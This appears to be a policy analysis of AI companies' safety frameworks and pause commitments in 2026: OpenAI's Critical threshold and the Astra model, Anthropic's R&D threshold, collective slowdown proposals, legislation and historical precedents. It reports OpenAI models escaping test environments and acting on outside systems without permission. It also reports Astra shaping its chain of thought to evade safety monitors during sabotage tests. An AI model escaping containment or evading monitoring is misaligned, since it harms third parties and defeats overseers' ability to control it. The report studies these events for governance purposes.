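Models now reach the AI research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods might each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold. Under version 3.4, AI that only kept progress steady while other sources of growth faded would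 not count.

Less than nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the prospectus's successive drafts. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model had not reached the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

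METR had access to the unredacted version of the company's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

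The old policy defined its AI R&D-5 threshold in much the same way, and Anthropic associated it with security against state-backed attackers. If the old promise had still applied, the company would probably have had to build that security, invoke its escape clause or pause. Under version 3.4 it has to pursue the plans in the table's last row, some of which it had already carried out. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company reports its risks more readily when the report does not oblige it to stop. It equally supports the critics, because Anthropic declared the threshold crossed when doing so no longer threatened its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company delayed that model by six weeks at the end of November to improve its safeguards, but its plans for the threshold had not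 called for a delay.

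## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the training pauses of 2026

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a written rule requiring it to halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model. Less than six months later, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was capable of the kind of cyberattack the rule was meant to cover. It paused part of the work, added safeguards and released the model in September.

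### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability and sets two capability thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the laboratory work without human help |
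| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or for several months delivers advances in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

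At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards against the model's dangers during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model this capable could do harm without being released if a thief stole it, a malicious employee misused it or it took unauthorised actions itself.

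The April 2025 text describes security controls for High models at length. For Critical models, it only requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic had similarly left its upper safety levels blank in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

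This exit condition is easy to satisfy because OpenAI itself specifies the standard that ends the halt. After that, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch preferred the second version to the first but complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

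### Who decides, and the rival clause

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary. The group may ask outside experts for their opinions.

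OpenAI can also lower its own requirements if another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 clause was looser because it could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

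The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to. Once a rival offers an unguarded model of similar ability, attackers can use that one, so loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the total danger. A more careless rival makes the condition easier to meet, and OpenAI could lower its safeguards to the rival's level. The advisory group also considers competitors' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce this separately.

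OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its four main statements on Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. In August the company announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework, but no third version seems to have appeared by early December, so OpenAI took its first Critical model through development and release under a text it had expected to update beforehand.

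### From the July breach to the release of Astra

In July 2026 and again on 20 September, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environments and acted on outside systems without permission. The systems affected in July included those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI discovered the July breach on the 20th. It stopped running its leading models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that this pause began in late July.

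Astra had no part in the July breach, but its test results in early August were also bad news. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

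OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need a little longer to do this safely", but "hopefully not too long" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026).

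OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it disclosed the two-week pause. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research there first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations had continued, so even then the slowdown was partial.

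OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

### What OpenAI added before release

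The new safeguards fell into two groups. The first was meant to stop people from misusing Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and in tests with jailbreaks it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers similar to Anthropic's were supposed to catch the requests that Astra failed to refuse, and OpenAI treated accounts that looked risky more strictly.

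The others guarded against the model acting on its own. In a test based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, both inside the company and for customers. If the monitors detect an apparent breach of a critical security boundary inside the company, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

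OpenAI admitted a weakness in the monitoring on the day of release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI said these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. Both may be true, but monitoring was an important safeguard, and it had become less dependable for the model that most needed it.

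### The second pause

The September breach occurred 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. It was the first breach OpenAI had reported since the August security measures, and Kahn concluded that those measures had been insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its controls and stopped training and testing its most capable models. Its head of preparedness for self-improving AI wrote that the models would stay off until the company had hardened its systems further.

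Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the breach, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The public learned of this on 23 October, when OpenAI said it now trained its leading models without internet access, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found gaps there as well.

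### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its caution had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned a competitive cost again in a November essay, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has apparently given no figure for lost sales or lost ground, so outsiders can only estimate the cost.

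The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or about 7% of a year. They stopped reinforcement learning on the most capable models, the work most likely to decide who leads. The hold on the largest run lasted about a month if it began with the July pause. The length of the delay to Astra's release is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a date. The model came out 27 days after the 7 August warning, but some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparation.

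Monitoring may be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, meaning the running of a model rather than the adjustment of its weights. The same computing power would then support 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the model activity it supported before, and unlike a pause, this 17% loss does not end. The estimate varies a great deal between jobs and applies only to monitored ones, so the effect on OpenAI's total capacity must be smaller.

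OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also slow or stop customers' legitimate work at times, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Security firms that wanted the strongest functions had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this would also delay some defenders trying to fix their systems.

None of this shows that OpenAI lost its place to a competitor. Its rivals Anthropic and Meta had similar trouble, and had to disclose breaches by their own models in the same few weeks. Anthropic's leaders had argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind, but they were talking about pauses of many months or years, and a two-week pause is too short to test that.

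### The rule or the embarrassment

The dates and OpenAI's own explanations give mixed support for the idea that its Critical threshold caused everything the company stopped in 2026.

| What OpenAI did | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks from late July | The July breach |
| Stopped Astra work that fell short of the new controls | From 7 August | Astra might be Critical |
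| Held its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Both, and the need for safer training environments |
| Delayed Astra's release | Until 3 September | Astra might be, and then was, Critical |
| Stopped training and testing its most capable models | After the September breach, until 1 October | The September breach |

The July pause began before the warning about Astra, so the threshold cannot have caused it. The framework does not name a security breach as a trigger for pausing. If there is evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI promises only to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are adequate. In September it went further and paused because of the breach and the gap it exposed, although one could argue that the framework already called for a pause, since OpenAI had a Critical model by then and a hole in its defences meant the safeguards required during development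 were inadequate.

The threshold does seem to have had some effect of its own. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and tests to every internal use of the model with tools, and moved Astra's work under the strictest controls. Since Astra had not been involved in the July breach, OpenAI could have presented it as unaffected and shipped it sooner. Instead it published the finding while it was still uncertain. Karnofsky had worried that a burdensome rule would discourage a company from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, but OpenAI had such a rule and disclosed early that it might have crossed one. The July breach probably made disclosure easier, because regulators and journalists were already watching and concealing the result would have looked much worse.

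The public evidence suggests that OpenAI kept its promise to add safeguards during development, as the framework requires for a Critical model, at least until the September breach showed that the safeguards were inadequate. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and let the rest continue while it was still working out its stronger requirements. Read literally, the promise required OpenAI to halt all of Astra's development until it had settled those requirements.

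OpenAI's framework calls for additional safeguards even for models that the company only forecasts will reach the Critical level. This weakens the defence that OpenAI found Astra to be Critical only on 1 September, by which time the controls existed. A better defence is that the drafters wanted no Critical model to be developed without protection, and stopping only the unprotected work serves that aim with less disruption. They would probably have accepted this, but they might have been less happy that nobody outside the company checked which work was protected.

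The test was also fairly mild because OpenAI could build the missing safeguards in weeks, much as Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready in May 2025. Nobody yet knows what OpenAI would do if a Critical model needed safeguards that took a year to build.

### OpenAI as judge of its own safeguards

OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests, decided that Astra was Critical, wrote the requirements, and decided that it had met them. It did not say in its four main statements on Astra whether the board's committee had reviewed any of this. The September breach is the best evidence of how reliable such self-assessment is. On 28 August the company considered its training environment safe enough to restart the run it had paused longest, and within a month a model had escaped from a test environment again.

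Outsiders later gained some access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻. Training had resumed three weeks earlier. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, as part of a wider review it began after the July breach.

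On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case before any leading reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make the arguments as rigorous as those industries do.

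The guidelines come closer to a real slowdown trigger than the framework does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, described the main provisions:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
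- A run stops automatically if staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered past a deadline.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the runs affected.

The automatic stop is the most useful of these, since nobody has to decide on the day that a pause is worth the money. It is also easier to establish that nobody has answered an alert than that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The vetoes let one worried executive stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company called the document a set of initial guidelines that it expected to change. It is also unclear whether a veto would bind the chief executive, who under the April 2025 framework still makes the final decision and can let a run go ahead.

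## Calls for a shared slowdown since September 2026

OpenAI decided on each of its 2026 pauses alone, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a company that stops by itself only falls behind. In September, the heads of the leading American AI companies began calling for the industry to slow down together.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could destroy humanity, had already asked every AI company in 2023 to stop its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the open letter, but no company paused. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, blamed the companies' incentives. Each company may think it is more careful than its rivals and so should keep going, and none could be confident that the others would stop. An effective pause would therefore have to be collective and verifiable.

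Fortune (2026) reported that by early September 2026 some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told the magazine that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

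### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, an essay that shaped the debate that followed. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

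Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had, not that they should halt development. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

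| Step | What it asks for | Whom it bound in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance | Nobody |

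The one promise in force was about inspection, and it did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Amodei considered inspection the key to verifying any later promise about pace. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

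Evaluators in this role can check and report, but they have no power to stop a training run. They make a breach easier to see, and they avoid part of the difficulty that arms inspectors face, because a non-profit that learns how a company trains its models is not a competitor that could copy the method.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to Amodei's second essay. METR's review that month gives some idea of what such access allows. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that, at Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff.

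### What the other companies endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other leaders responded to the September essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

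No one calling for a slowdown specified a date, a capability threshold or an amount by which to slow. Their statements resemble the question over dinner in Lohmann's example more than the vows in church. If one of the companies later trained its next model at full speed, its chief executive could say this was consistent with everything he had endorsed.

Altman said OpenAI would forgo selling shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At the end of the month, however, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and had just launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

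### The antitrust obstacle

On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Republican attorneys general had made a similar argument against the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

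The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work for any reason, and several may do so at once if each decides independently. The subscribers therefore have to show that the four companies made an agreement, and approving remarks posted hours apart are weak evidence of one.

An actual agreement to limit the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step calls for, would be much more exposed to antitrust liability, and a safety motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a small risk of defeat is expensive for companies with this many customers.

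Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

American courts generally protect companies' joint requests for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. Rivals that cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down can therefore still ask Congress to require it.

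### The White House Accord

President Trump offered something less than a law. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he published on his social network, Truth Social. The signatories were Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

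- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and the auditors.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or sets a condition under which it must stop. Companies that implemented all four would still have stronger oversight than OpenAI had in August, when it judged its own safeguards for Astra. Basu reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies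 were "accepting responsibility".

Eleven days after the antitrust suit, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's approval may not protect them from antitrust liability if they discuss the pace of development at those meetings. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had fixed prices.

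### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation and lists steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Three of those steps restrict the company's work on new models.

| Measure | What it restricts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation of models, moved from November to January | Anthropic being satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
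| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers against misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of a model that advances the frontier in research to improve later models, for 14 days after its training | Nothing stated; it is an experiment that may grow longer |

Anthropic's release pause was meant to let safety and security keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

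OpenAI had stopped training in September because one of its models escaped. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed training because it had decided its next models required a higher standard than it had reached, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. If so, this is the first delay in this account that a leading AI company imposed on its own training without being forced to by an accident or a threshold.

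Outsiders cannot easily confirm the six-week pretraining pause that Amodei declared. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph on LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause announced this publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

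The delay covers pretraining only, and research continues throughout. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead modelled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median effect at two or three days, but thought this slightly too low. Both judgements may be right, since a six-week delay can cause a company to fall behind its competitors without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

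The 14-day wait also costs less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the older model in the meantime. If a new model makes them *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets them back by

W(1 − 1/s)

as long as the work would take longer than the wait. When the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs under 5 days. When it triples the speed, the same wait costs more than 9. The rule therefore gets more burdensome, and more useful, as AI does more of the research. Lifland's model suggests that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout that period, it would put back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

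Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and can end the experiment at any time. But the rule's 14-day period makes it easier to check than a capability threshold.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI far more able than humans. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the two principles are that companies should agree on limits that change over time and that they should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could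 rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew.

Altman and Brockman's firmest statement in the essay is that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They wrote that every leading company should be willing to make this commitment. It would be hard to catch a company breaking it. AI already outperforms people at some tasks and trails them at others, so a limit on how far it may surpass them needs an agreed scale, and someone outside the company would have to measure against it.

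The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reported. Amodei wants to restrict this process, and Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's essay correct.

### Customers and investors

Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of a slowdown had unsettled some startups that build on the two companies' models. Investors seem to have minded less. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus and still raised $81 billion in its public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced the training delay.

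The rise in the share price suggests that investors thought the delay would cost little, or saw it as a sign that regulation would be favorable to Anthropic. But a single day's move can have many causes, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. A sharp fall would have been the first hard evidence that investors penalize an AI company for caution.

### Turning pledges into law

Amodei wants Congress to require all leading companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, to submit to outside testing, and to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, including one used only inside a company. He also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. The law would also block models that reached certain capability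 thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said states should remain free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing that they complied with the new law.

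*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals in Congress. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what would trigger a limit.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would decide whether to block a model based on its own view of that model, which leaves room for judgement and lobbying.

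Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the company would have to wait, whereas if the regulator only had the power to block releases, the company could go ahead. The EU changed the default for its fines in a similar way in 2011. Requiring approval only at release would still be too late for some dangers, since OpenAI's models escaped during internal research and testing.

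The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a slowdown trigger. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Had Congress passed it on the day of Amodei's second essay, they would have begun around the end of May 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months within which he feared a group of agents could take over the internet.

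Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift in favour of new restrictions. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

### Objections and replies

Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a kind of trigger, but it has no stated test, and Anthropic would decide when it had been met.

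He also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. His second essay puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but in his first he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". On his own figures, coordination among democracies would gain less time than he wants unless the lead grew.

The American lead might grow for reasons unrelated to safety. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips. In November, unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such chips in overseas data centres. Such a delay would lengthen the American lead even though nobody in China had chosen to slow down.

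The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's timescale is wrong. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. The group supports the legal waiting period but calculates that even 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

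Lifland would also rather cap the computing power companies spend on AI research than block models that cross a threshold without adequate safeguards. Such a cap is closer to the visible deeds Schelling recommended.

Early contacts with China answer a small part of this objection. Amodei welcomed a hotline on which the two governments would report AI incidents. But a hotline does not limit anything, and unlike the naval powers in 1922, the two governments have not discussed numerical limits in public.

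RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with some rough odds. If the company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome when it goes fast and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but any company can use it, and Lawfare had described the same belief as the reason no company stops. If Anthropic and OpenAI each think they are the more careful company, both continue, even if both would accept slowing down together for a 90% chance.

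Other critics suspect the leaders want a slowdown because it suits them. On the night of the September endorsements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit) or an "election-season psyop". Amodei gives the charge some support in his first essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since the company in front would stay there if every company slowed equally.

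Anthropic's delay is a partial answer to the charge. The company announced it four weeks after the midterm elections, and a leader that slows down alone lets its rivals gain on it. The charge is stronger against the shared limits that Amodei and Altman want, unless a regulator or another outsider sets them.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy behind the essays. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because recruits who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turn down why. Mowshowitz thinks the practices at that "top" are still badly inadequate, and that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to build faster too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leader has more influence on its rivals' safety practices. He also says the method works to some extent for a company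 that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind without losing all its influence, which weakens the main reason it gave in February for dropping its promise to pause.

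## What separated the commitments that held from those that did not

The limits that Amodei and Altman want from the AI industry resemble many promises that governments and companies made in calm conditions and later came under pressure to break. The table compares nineteen of these promises. The time to the test runs from the promise to the point when keeping it became difficult, and identifying that point is sometimes a matter of judgement.

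| Promise | Pressure | Outcome | Time to the test | How long it then lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German debt brake, 2009 | Pandemic, energy crisis, rearmament | Suspended 2020–23, held 2024, amended 2025 | 11 years | 5 years |
| Swiss debt brake, 2001 | Pandemic | Held, with the repayment deadline amended | 19 years | Still in force |
| EU deficit limit, 1997 | French and German deficits | Abandoned 2003, amended 2005 | 5 years | 1 year |
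| EU deficit limit, as tightened in 2011 | Pandemic, then war in Ukraine | Suspended 2020–23, then amended | 9 years | Days |
| French promise to defend Czechoslovakia, 1925 | German threats | Abandoned | 13 years | Weeks |
| US defence treaty with Taiwan, 1954 | Chinese shelling | Held | Under 4 years | Throughout |
| Naval limits, 1922 | Japanese expansion | Battleship numbers held to 1936, then abandoned | 9 years | 5 years |
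| SALT II, 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Largely held, then abandoned | 6 months | Nearly 7 years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russian and Chinese missiles | Abandoned | About 21 years | About 11 years |
| New START, 2011 | War in Ukraine | Inspections abandoned, missile limits apparently held | 11 years | 4 years, to its expiry |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | War with Russia, or fear of one | Abandoned: five members withdrew, and Ukraine suspended it | 25 years | About 3 years |
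| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Pentagon contracts, rivals' military work | Held at first, abandoned 2025 | 4 months | Over 6 years |
| Enel's emissions-linked bonds, from 2019 | Energy crisis | Held, by paying the penalty | Up to 3 years | Throughout |
| BP's output cut, 2020 | High oil prices | Amended 2023, abandoned 2025 | 18 months | 3 years |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 | American political and legal threats | Amended, then abandoned | Under 2 years | About 3 years |
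| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023 | Demand for chips | Abandoned, according to press reports | Months | 10 months at most |
| Anthropic's promise to add safeguards, 2023 | A model near the biological threshold | Held, after a late amendment | 20 months | Still in force |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Competition, higher thresholds approaching | Abandoned before any trigger | 29 months | Never triggered |
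| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level, 2023 | Astra's hacking ability | Held in part | 32 months | 4 weeks, to Astra's release |

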